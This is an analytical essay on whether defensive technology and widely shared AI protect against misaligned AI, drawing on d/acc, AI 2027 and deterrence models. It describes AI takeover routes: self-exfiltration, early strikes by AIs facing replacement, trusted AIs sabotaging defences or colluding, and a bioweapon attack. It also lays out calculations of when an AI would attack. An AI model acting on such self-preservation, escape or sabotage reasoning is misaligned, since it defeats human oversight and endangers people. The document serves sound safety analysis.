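# Do Defensive Technology and Widely Shared AI Protect Against Misaligned AI, or Only Against Human Misuse?

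## The strategy, the question and the two kinds of threat

Supporters of the diffusion-and-defence strategy want to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by spreading capable AI among many people, companies and countries, and by having society invest in technology that makes attacks fail, such as better-secured software, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. They contrast this with restriction, in which governments or leading companies keep the most capable systems in the hands of a few controlled developers. The strategy's name is a label of convenience. Supporters use the terms d/acc, societal adaptation or resilience, and they disagree about how much restriction should remain alongside it.

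Most of their examples involve a human attacker, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen or a fraudster who wants a password. Many of the people most worried about AI are concerned instead about an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The people who proposed the strategy give different answers on whether defences designed to stop human attackers would also work against such a system.

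### Where the strategy comes from

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. The investor Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" the month before, and a movement called e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism", was urging faster progress in nearly all technology. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm and thought that even a decade's delay would do great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and he wanted builders to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". He took the last word from an older proposal in the effective altruism movement to promote technologies that favour defence and discourage those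 that favour offence.

Buterin's argument is as much political as technical. He distrusted plans that depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and he thought good defences would reduce the need for such power. If vaccines arrive quickly, authorities have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains, he argued, help it to survive with very little central authority. He sorted the protective technologies into four domains: resilient physical infrastructure, biological defence, cyber-defence and "info-defence". He distinguished cyber-defence from info-defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, which is easy when a thief breaks into a digital wallet but much harder when someone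 publishes a misleading post.

After laying this out, Buterin conceded that it "does not yet address the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than any human. He was worried about what researchers call instrumental convergence. Gathering resources and securing one's own safety help with a very wide range of goals, and humans both take up resources and threaten that safety. He doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance, and he placed his hopes in joining human minds more and more closely to machines. So the founding text of d/acc does not claim that defensive technology solves the problem of misaligned AI.

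Buterin went further in *d/acc* (2025), his review of the idea a year later. He asked how an AI would take over the world and paired each route with a defence: cyber-defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it creates a "super-plague", and info-defence if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. As a design rule, he said the technology should keep people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge. He later defended these pairings of routes and defences at more length in a reply to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeover.

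The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that the world could build all these defences with half a century to prepare, but that strong AI might be only three years away. In reply, he proposed legal liability for AI harms, perhaps extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support a mechanism in industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He described both measures as temporary stopgaps to allow time for something more stable. By his own account, therefore, the defences may depend on someone restraining AI while they are built.

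A second source of the strategy, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), is more academic and less tied to any political programme. It starts from the falling cost of building AI. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more actors can afford to train powerful models, monitoring them all becomes impractical and, according to the paper, undesirable. Users who have a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) can also strip out its safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal the weights.

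Their framework follows harm along a chain of five steps. Somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, it comes into a harmful use, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, and the authors define it as reducing the expected damage from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It comes in three forms:

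- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Against spear phishing, which means deceptive emails written for one particular victim, a company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- *Defence* accepts that the emails arrive and lowers the chance that they succeed, through staff training, warning tools and limits on who can open sensitive files.
- *Remedy* accepts that the intruder gets in and limits what follows, for instance by keeping some false and misleading documents on the company's servers.

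Resilience, in their usage, is a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language version, compares it with road safety. Thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, British road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing.

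Bernardi and colleagues examine three threats. Two involve people who use AI to do harm, by manipulating elections or committing cyberterrorism. The third is loss of control to AI decision-makers, where nobody intends harm. Companies, ministries and armies hand over decisions because the AI seems cheaper or better, until AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. If those systems are misaligned, the result could be an existential catastrophe. The suggested adaptations include limits on automation in high-stakes roles, mandatory human review, audits, whistleblower protection, and agencies that could remove a harmful AI decision-maker much as antitrust authorities intervene against companies.

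So the framework does cover misaligned AI. But the danger in this example is gradual over-reliance, not an attack, and one of the listed defences is heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish. That is alignment research, and a backstop is meant to protect people if alignment research fails. The paper offers the examples as aids to brainstorming and doesn't claim that the measures would work. Its definition also holds the spread of a capability fixed, which makes sense when the AI is a tool that people pass around, but less sense when the AI might copy itself.

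The fullest case against restriction is *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because they think governments cannot enforce it and it creates single points of failure. If a few companies hold all the capability and a leak or failed safeguard lets it out, they argue, a society that relied on restriction has no other defence. They want resilience instead, with the first line of defence "downstream" of the model. Against phishing, that means email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same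 whether it comes from a marketer or a thief.

Many of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor list, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and stronger democratic institutions, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They expect others, including open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders and competition among regulators, to help if AI is a normal technology, but warn that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing this second group cautiously and being ready to change course. Spreading AI widely could therefore strengthen defences against human criminals while making a misaligned AI harder to control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they again argued for resilience over government restrictions on what companies may release, and discussed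 why governments have been so reluctant to pay for it.

### Who has the bad intent

A team at Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, offers the clearest way of telling the two threats apart. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group severe harms from AI partly by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. In *misuse*, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The user is the adversary. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and the AI itself is the adversary. They take "knowingly" very broadly, so that it covers a learned bias as well as cases where training has led a model to treat a harmful act as good. The system need not be hiding anything. (They deal separately with mistakes, in which the AI causes harm without knowing it,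 and with structural risks, in which no single actor is at fault.)

DeepMind draws the line there because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people by training the model to refuse, vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the weights against theft. All of these measures depend on keeping the capability and the bad actor apart, which is impossible when the bad actor is the AI itself. DeepMind's plan for misalignment begins with training a model that does not pursue the wrong goals, which requires good oversight of what it does. If that fails, the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its permissions and monitoring it constantly.

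Shah and colleagues list "societal readiness", such as using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, among the measures against misuse. A patched weakness is closed to every intruder, though, so this classification does not show that such measures protect only against humans. Shah and colleagues also expect mixed cases, such as a misaligned AI recruiting a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, for which they would combine measures against misuse and misalignment. But they do not argue that defences aimed at human attackers also work against AI ones, and they leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

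Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment similarly, as AI acting against the intent of its developer or user, but their main example is quite different. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also consider deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under testing and turns harmful once it has enough power, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat this as an engineering problem in which the defender has advantages, including the ability to examine the system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter, as further measurements settled whether a recently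 discovered asteroid would hit the Earth.

The argument from early failure holds for the clumsy robot but is much weaker for a system that can tell a test from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had started doing this more often over the previous year. The report, written with guidance from over 100 experts, also separates the two threats, discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

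### What a defence has to withstand

The strategy's central idea is the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. Suppose a bicycle is chained up outside a railway station. If a cheap cutter gets through the chain in seconds, the balance favours the thief. A hardened steel lock that takes a noisy power tool and several minutes to cut shifts the balance towards the owner, even though a determined thief can still win. Insurance shifts it further by making the loss easier to bear. The balance also depends on who is attacking. The lock works partly because the thief fears being caught during those few minutes, so it gives less protection than its maker intended against a thief without that fear.

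Nobody has settled whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Bernardi, in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, calls it difficult to tell and thinks ideology has driven the debate more than evidence has. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, at least for computer security, because defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Bernardi and colleagues add that widely available AI may lag behind the best, which would let defenders use the stronger systems first. Both points are reasonable when the attacker is a criminal using an older model. But they depend on the defender's AI working for the defender, and a misaligned AI could itself be the strongest system available.

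That suggests a stricter test than whether a defence stops attacks in general. A defence covers misaligned AI only if it still works when the attacker adapts to it, coordinates many copies of itself and gathers its own resources. For example, an adaptive attacker facing an email filter would rewrite its messages until they pass, as patient human criminals do. Many copies working together could try thousands of companies at once and share whatever gets through, so a warning from one victim might reach the next too late. If the defenders close the accounts and cut off the money behind the campaign, a human gang may have to stop, but an AI that can earn or steal money and rent computers could start again. A filter might meet the first condition and fail the others, or it might be good enough to stop the attacker despite all three advantages.

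On one view, the test changes very little, because the same defences apply whoever launches the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in their Knight Institute essay, writing that hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, built against misuse, "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks". Buterin relies on the same idea when he pairs takeover routes with defences. An AI that wants to do damage in the physical world has to act through something, such as a computer network, a pathogen or a person it has persuaded, and a barrier placed there works against humans and AIs alike. The view also has a practical merit, because people who disagree about whether AI will ever turn on its makers can still agree to make software more secure.

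The opposing view is that a misaligned AI is a different kind of opponent, and that closing the known routes of attack is not enough if it is better than the defenders at finding new ones. Buterin himself put this strongly in *My techno-optimism*, writing that against a superintelligent AI thinking a thousand times faster than people, "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own. That is an extreme case, and a misaligned AI could be far less capable and still dangerous, or so limited that ordinary security would stop it. How far the first view holds therefore depends on how capable the misaligned AI is when it acts and what it already has access to.

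## Describing the misaligned AI that a defence must stop

"Misaligned AI" covers very different opponents. One might be a coding agent that breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its work. Another might be a system that advises a government for years before acting against it. Securing the server could stop the coding agent but not the adviser, which the government has already given access. So anyone judging a defence first has to write down which AI it should stop.

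Official definitions do not settle what kind of AI a defence must stop. Policy documents usually refer to "loss of control", and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which reviews such definitions, notes significant differences between those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the International AI Safety Report, both of which came out of large international consultations. More usefully, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for losing control: an AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment matters to a defender as much as capability and propensity, which discussions of rogue AI tend to focus on, because it determines what the AI can already reach when it acts.

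### Four positions

The most ordinary attacker is an agent that exceeds its task while trying to complete it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to change systems that nobody mentioned. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which borrows from criminology, lists exploring beyond authorised scope as one of five misaligned motives, alongside self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI and sycophancy. Some of the 2026 incidents were of this kind. Such an agent can do serious damage, but it has no plan beyond the job, so it has no reason to hide for months or to carry on after someone ends the task.

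An AI that has copied its weights to computers its developer cannot reach is in a different situation, because nobody monitors it and nobody can retrain it. But it has to find its own money and computing power, and it needs people or robots for anything physical. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do alone, has analysed whether an agent could sustain itself this way. If the AI succeeds, it could spend months earning or stealing money, gathering human followers and preparing an attack. Once the authorities notice, they may have few good options, because they cannot switch off computers they cannot find, and shutting down the internet would be extremely damaging and might only postpone the problem. The AI could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by offering its services to a hostile government or setting up a laboratory to build a more capable successor.

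Some AI systems might strike early because they expect to be replaced. Developers release new models every few months, and an AI whose aims differ from its developer's may have no reason to think the next model will share its aims. Such a system could be much better and faster than people at hacking without being better at long-term planning. Its attack would begin inside the developer or soon after an escape. It would exploit targets that are already fragile, such as power grids, payment systems, industrial controls and people open to blackmail, and it might try to get someone to synthesise a known pathogen. It could not expect to win outright, so it would probably try to create enough chaos to survive and gather resources.

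A defender can't rely on a misaligned AI to wait for better odds, as a common objection assumes it would. Waiting only makes sense for an AI that expects to be around later. An AI could also strike early because its goal is much smaller than taking over the world, or because it misjudges its chances, as people do. These possibilities don't make an early strike likely.

The remaining attacker is a system that companies and governments trust, and that gathers power before acting. The best-known description of one is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on its system Agent-4 for AI research and for its own cybersecurity. Signs appear that Agent-4 is working against the company, but they are circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so an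 oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 does not try to escape. It uses its 300,000 copies, which work at sixty times human speed, to design a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 and not OpenBrain.

By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries let their AIs run new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The two governments then make peace by replacing both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The AIs proposed this arrangement, which is really a bargain between them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones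 to kill the survivors.

The scenario puts the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control at December 2027, two and a half years before the plague. Humans permit most of what happens in between. Agent-5 largely follows the rules, and the authors think the story would hold even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because of competition and trust, from active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. In the scenario's race ending, passive loss of control makes active loss of control possible.

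*AI 2027* is a story, and its details are not evidence that events would go this way. It compares guessing such systems' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and does not insist on this version. A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, and differs from the original on whether the company would simply shut Agent-4 down after learning it was misaligned.

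An AI's position can also change. If a trusted system learns that its developer plans to retire it, it may have little to lose, and it would begin any early strike with far better access than a newly trained model would have.

### Compared with a person who has the same model

Most defensive planning is about a person with a capable model and bad intentions. The table compares that person with the four AI attackers. The entries describe typical cases, so a particular attacker may differ.

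| Attacker | Source of skill and persistence | Copies acting together | Needs from people | Stands to lose | Legitimate access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person misusing a model | The person, with the model's help | As many as the person can pay for and direct | Suppliers, perhaps accomplices | Freedom, money, possibly life | The person's own accounts |
| Agent exceeding its task | The AI, until the task ends | Those working on the task | Nothing beyond the tools it has | Little that affects its choices | Whatever the task required |
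| AI outside its developer's control | The AI, for months or longer | As many as it can find computers for | Money, computing power, physical work | Its computers and its hiding places | None, unless it buys, steals or tricks its way in |
| AI striking early | The AI, in a hurry | Those already running, plus any it starts on stolen machines | Physical work, perhaps through blackmail | Little, because it expects replacement | Some, inside the developer |
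| Trusted AI | The AI, for years | Hundreds of thousands or more | Continued trust and permission | A strong position that improves with time | Company, government and military systems |

The likelihood of an attack depends heavily on whether a person or the AI supplies the skill and persistence. A person who wants to build a biological weapon with an AI's help has to keep the project going, ask the right questions, word them subtly enough to get past the developer's safeguards, and solve whatever the AI can't. People with both the wish and the competence to do this are presumably rare. An AI outside its developer's control would remove that limit. It could acquire money, recruit followers, train them to do the laboratory work and direct them for six months or so, using tens of thousands of model queries that no provider is watching. The followers would not need to understand the whole plan.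 So even if human misuse is unlikely to produce such a weapon, it doesn't follow that a rogue AI is equally unlikely to.

This comparison assumes that the AI can run a months-long project without help. A model might answer a biologist's questions very well and still be unable to do that, in which case the human misuser is more dangerous than the AI. The comparison also assumes that the AI is unmonitored, which is not true of an agent working inside its developer's systems.

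The number of copies matters partly because copies of one model differ from members of a gang, who quarrel, inform on each other and fear prison individually. In *AI 2027*, a single copy of Agent-4 does not care about being shut down, because that happens to copies all the time, but the collective does try to preserve itself, so the threat of deleting one copy would not deter any of them. Kokotajlo made the related point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. He was describing a world that has handed most of its work to AI, and his point applies much less to an escaped system that can afford only a few machines.

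Whether an AI can be deterred depends partly on what it stands to lose. Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), conceded that defences might not give humans a clean victory over a powerful AI, but argued that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI in a powerful position from attacking. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption: its Agent-5 could attempt a coup in late 2027, but waits because people might still manage to shut it down. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that expects to be replaced anyway, since it would lose almost nothing if its attack failed. A defence can therefore deter the most powerful AI but not a weaker one. If the AI is trusted, deterrence may only delay an attack. In the same scenario, Consensus-1 delays its betrayal for unusually long because each month of waiting improves its chance of success.

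Unlike everyone else in the table, the trusted AI has legitimate access. A bank can check who opens an account, and a laboratory can check who orders a dangerous material, but these checks do little if the AI already runs the accounts department or the laboratory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues more generally in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a misaligned system could do more harm if people let it act more freely, give it more tools and connect it to more important systems. It also finds that policymakers are less aware of misalignment than of misuse.

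### Whether it matters who began the attack

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by sending them off to act autonomously. From then on, the attack looks much like one that the AI chose for itself, and the two differ only in "the very first bit". A hospital that finds its records encrypted, for example, cannot tell whether a person told an AI to do it.

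Ngo saw the same overlap in technical work. Monitoring a model's behaviour takes many of the same tools as monitoring its users. An AI that behaves well at first and misbehaves later is hard to detect for the same reasons as a back door, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. When one AI sends another a message that makes it misbehave, the problem resembles jailbreaking, in which a person words a request to get round a model's safeguards. Ngo proposed that researchers talk instead about a "misaligned coalition", meaning any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. He thought that nobody usually needs to know who is in charge of the coalition.

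Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, also doubted that sorting disasters by who wanted them helps much with specific scenarios. Grace thought a likely route to disaster was AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about.

Ngo is right about any defence that acts at the target, such as the hospital's backups, which work equally well whoever began the attack. But his examples show that misaligned AIs differ greatly. He contrasted an AI on a server in the Bahamas with one that a company has deployed to a million people and one that runs throughout a major military, and called these "very different threat models". These differences are a good reason to classify attackers by position, whether or not a person is involved.

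The difference between human and AI attackers also lasts longer than Ngo's "first bit". When a provider catches a customer planning an attack, it can close the account, and the police can arrest the customer. Neither step works on an AI that has its own computers. The difference is smaller when a person runs an open-weight model on private hardware, because no provider can cut off that model either, but the police can still look for the person.

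### Testing one attacker and claiming another

Suppose a power company tests an AI agent against a copy of its network, and the agent fails to break in. This is good evidence that the network can withstand agents that exceed their task, and some evidence that it can withstand an AI attacking from outside. It is no evidence about an AI that already manages the network, as Agent-4 manages OpenBrain's security. Since that is the strongest of the three attackers and the test mainly covered the weakest, the company could not conclude that the grid is safe from misaligned AI.

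The exchange between Buterin and Kokotajlo shows how easily this can happen in a more careful argument. Buterin took the final strike in the race ending and considered the AI's weapons one at a time. He argued that cleaner air and rapid detection of infections would limit the plague, that nearly flawless code would resist hacking, and that personal AI assistants would help people resist persuasion. He said these defences would succeed only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control ran physical security, Consensus-1 could not hack everyone else's defences at once, and it did not control information so completely that nobody wanted to prepare.

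By 2030 in the scenario, at least some of these conditions no longer hold, because the AI has captured governments and media and commands the robot forces of both superpowers. Buterin is therefore mostly testing his defences against a very powerful outsider. He acknowledged this, and thought governments could still meet the first condition by choosing locally developed and open-source security technology over the next few years. His conclusion depends on these conditions, so it would be a mistake to repeat it without them.

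In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that the defences would prevent a single blow from ending the war, but not that they would defeat Consensus-1, the scenario's misaligned AI. To win, he wrote, France would have to not only protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hacking but also defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

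Abram Demski raised a different problem in the same discussion. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they would develop the defensive technology. If a device threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson thought such sabotage might expose the AI. Employees could ask it for the fifty most promising defensive projects, have human experts draw up their own list, and treat any good idea the AI had missed as a warning. But he doubted that a company would go to that much trouble. Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. He expected people never to agree that this proved anything.

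Critics can make the reverse mistake of dismissing a defence because a trusted superintelligence could get round it. Demski argued that such a system would probably find a better method than any humans could list. If he is right, blocking known routes will not be enough to stop that attacker. But secure software could still stop a database agent that has found an old password, or make an early strike fail before the AI gains a foothold.

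## Sorting defences by whether they work on motive, access or the attack itself

Defences can work on an attacker's motive, their access to tools, or the attack itself. A town worried about burglary can send burglars to prison, stop shops from selling lock-picking tools to strangers, or fit stronger doors. Prison deters only burglars who mind going there, and the rule for shops stops only those who need a shop to get tools, while a stronger door works against anyone who tries it. The same distinction matters for defences against AI because AI attackers vary so much in what they have to lose and what they can already reach.

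A *deterrence-based defence* makes the attacker expect to lose more than it gains, but does not stop an attack that has begun. Criminal penalties for hacking are the usual example. Another comes from a common view of computer security, which Buterin describes and rejects in *My response to AI 2027*. On this view, nobody can write secure software, so the best policy is to patch flaws quickly and keep a private stock of other flaws to deter attackers.

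An *access-based defence* limits who can obtain a material, service or account. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens, and governments can control who receives advanced AI chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw nearly the same line between motive and access in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that great powers can restrain each other's "intent" by threatening retaliation, but that terrorists are less predictable, so states should limit their "capabilities" by keeping dangerous materials, chips and AI models away from them.

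An *actor-agnostic defence* blocks or absorbs an attack whoever or whatever launches it. Two of Buterin's examples are sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the computer, and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. A filter removes the same share of a virus whether a terrorist, a careless laboratory or an AI released it. But the defence still depends on who builds and runs it, and an AI trusted to do that for the filters can turn them off.

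### Placing a mixed defence

Most real measures belong to more than one class. To classify a measure, it helps to ask how much protection it would still give against an attacker that doesn't care about being caught, and then against one that already has legitimate access. The bicycle lock outside the railway station does badly against the first attacker because it relies partly on the thief's fear of arrest.

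Controls on AI chips are a harder case. In the version Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a seller applies for a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors check that the chips are where the buyer says they are. Smugglers face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. The chips could also stop working if someone moved them to an unauthorised country or they failed to receive a regular electronic authorisation.

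The licence is access-based and the fines are deterrence-based. The fines can work even against an AI that fears nothing if it needs a human smuggler, who fears punishment just as much when the secret customer is an AI. The self-disabling chip comes closest to being actor-agnostic because it doesn't rely on fear. But an AI that rents time on properly licensed chips gets past all of these measures. Overall, chip controls are an access-based defence that holds back an AI only if it has to obtain its chips illegally. Customer checks by cloud and payment firms similarly combine different classes of defence.

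Some measures can only be classified by the response they trigger. An intrusion alarm that only produces a police report is a deterrent, which an attacker beyond the reach of the police can ignore, but one that cuts off the compromised account within seconds blocks whoever is using it. Funders and governments often describe detection as a defence in itself, so it is worth asking what response follows.

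### When the fear of losing is enough

Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will probably fail. Prison can deter a bank robber in the first way and a good vault in the second, but the vault still works against a robber who isn't deterred. An actor-agnostic defence can therefore deter attacks as well as block them, but it may also block attacks without deterring them.

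A simple calculation shows when deterrence works. Suppose an attacker's present position is worth V to it and a successful attack would give it B. The attack succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the defenders punish the attacker with probability q, and the punishment costs it C. If they don't punish it, it goes back to its old position. The expected value of attacking is then

pB + (1 − p)(V − qC)

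and the value of doing nothing is V. Subtracting one from the other, an attack pays when

p(B − V) > (1 − p)qC

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Punishment raises q or C, while denial lowers p, which both reduces the expected gain and increases the expected loss.

The numbers in the following table are illustrations and do not estimate any real attacker.

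| Attacker | Values | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | p = 0.1, B − V = 100, q = 0.5, C = 50 | 10 | 22.5 | Does not attack |
| AI about to be replaced | V and C near zero | p × B | Near zero | Attacks at any p above zero |
| AI already powerful | B = 100, V = 80, q = 1, C = 80 | 20p | 80(1 − p) | Attacks only if p exceeds 0.8 |

The threat of prison only narrowly deters the criminal. If the police caught only one failed attacker in five, the expected loss would fall to 9 and the attack would be worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could have this effect, because AI-assisted attacks may be harder for victims to trace. AI could also make the criminal more likely to succeed. If p rose to 0.3 and the police caught failed attackers as often as before, the gain would be 30 and the expected loss 17.5. AI may therefore weaken deterrence against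 human attackers too.

The right side of the inequality is close to zero for an AI that is about to be replaced. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reaches the same conclusion through a legal argument. AI systems are their developer's property, and a developer has strong reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the developer's. An AI that expects this cannot become much worse off, so the threat of further penalties would do little to deter it.

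Better defences still matter against such an AI. If they cut its chance of success from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, it will attack anyway, but nineteen in twenty attacks will fail. An attacker with nothing to lose may try again, however. If it survives its failures, and each of ten independent attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that is good enough against a criminal who gets one attempt may be far too weak against such an AI.

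"Nothing to lose" is an extreme case, because an AI's successor might share some of its aims. If an attacker is certain to lose everything it had when its attack fails, then q = 1 and C = V, and the condition for attacking simplifies to p > V/B. An AI that expects its replacement to achieve 5 per cent of what victory would bring is therefore deterred if its chance of success is below 5 per cent. Such an AI has only a small stake in the present arrangement, so only very good defences would deter it.

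An AI can have reason to seize control without knowing that it will be replaced. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an AI that earns a fixed reward at every step until humans shut it down, but that can seize control and run for ever in exchange for a one-time loss of reward. Suppose that the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step and the AI values the next step's reward at 99 per cent of the present one's. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps of reward, while seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting the loss. Seizing control is therefore the better choice for the AI unless the loss is more than about 49 steps of reward.

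This result depends heavily on how patient the AI is. If the AI values the next step's reward at 90 per cent of the present one's, Saklakov's formulas make confrontation slightly worse than cooperation, even when confrontation carries no penalty. The model helps explain where a motive could come from, but it assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it leaves out how a defence might affect the AI's chances.

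None of these calculations applies to an agent that exceeds its task, because it is not comparing a takeover with its present position. A legal penalty has no effect on it unless its training or instructions have made it avoid such penalties. The useful defences against such an agent limit its access or block its actions.

### Testing two claims about deterrence

Buterin had the table's powerful AI in mind when he argued that a likely partial failure would be a strong deterrent, and with these numbers he is right. If defences reduce the AI's chance of success from 90 per cent to 70 per cent, humanity would still probably lose a war, but the AI does better by not starting one. This is an attractive feature of his argument, because deterring a war requires much weaker defences than winning one.

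But the argument holds only if the AI loses a lot when its attack fails. If the AI usually goes on to win the wider war, as Kokotajlo expected, it loses little from a partial failure. Suppose the survivors inflict the full loss only one time in four. The AI then attacks whenever its chance of success exceeds 50 per cent, so a defence that leaves it with a 70 per cent chance no longer deters it.

The strength of the deterrent also depends on how much more the AI wants. The table's powerful AI already has 80 per cent of what victory would bring. If victory were worth 1,000 to it and its present position still 80, it would attack whenever its chance of winning exceeded 8 per cent. Buterin's deterrent is therefore convincing against an AI that is fairly satisfied with its position and expects to keep it, but much weaker against one with very large ambitions.

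In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) start from the opposite case, in which attackers cannot be deterred. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. They argue that if powerful AI spreads to many people, some will be suicide terrorists or others whom no retaliation can hurt. Deterrence then fails, and "it is necessary to actually defend against each offensive technology".

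The first part of this argument follows from the deterrence condition. A suicide terrorist has a C near zero, and so does an AI about to be replaced. Barnett and Scher were writing about human terrorists, but their reasoning depends only on how little the attacker can lose, so it also applies to that AI. It doesn't apply to every misaligned AI, since the powerful AI has a great deal to lose.

The second part is too strong. An attacker who fears nothing may still be unable to get what the attack requires, and Barnett and Scher themselves suggest monitoring DNA synthesis and controlling the supply chains of dangerous technologies. Not every weapon needs its own defence either, because an air filter works against many pathogens. Barnett and Scher's conclusion does hold for an attacker that has nothing to lose and already has what it needs, such as a trusted AI about to be retired. Defenders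 can then only block or absorb the attack.

They doubt this is achievable. They call effective defence in all relevant domains "a very strong requirement" and expect biological weapons in particular to be much easier to use than to stop. They do accept that defensive technology could avoid some of the risks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state races to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it is complete. They might begin with spying and secret tampering with the training process, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has a reason not to start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think great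 powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy and nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles.

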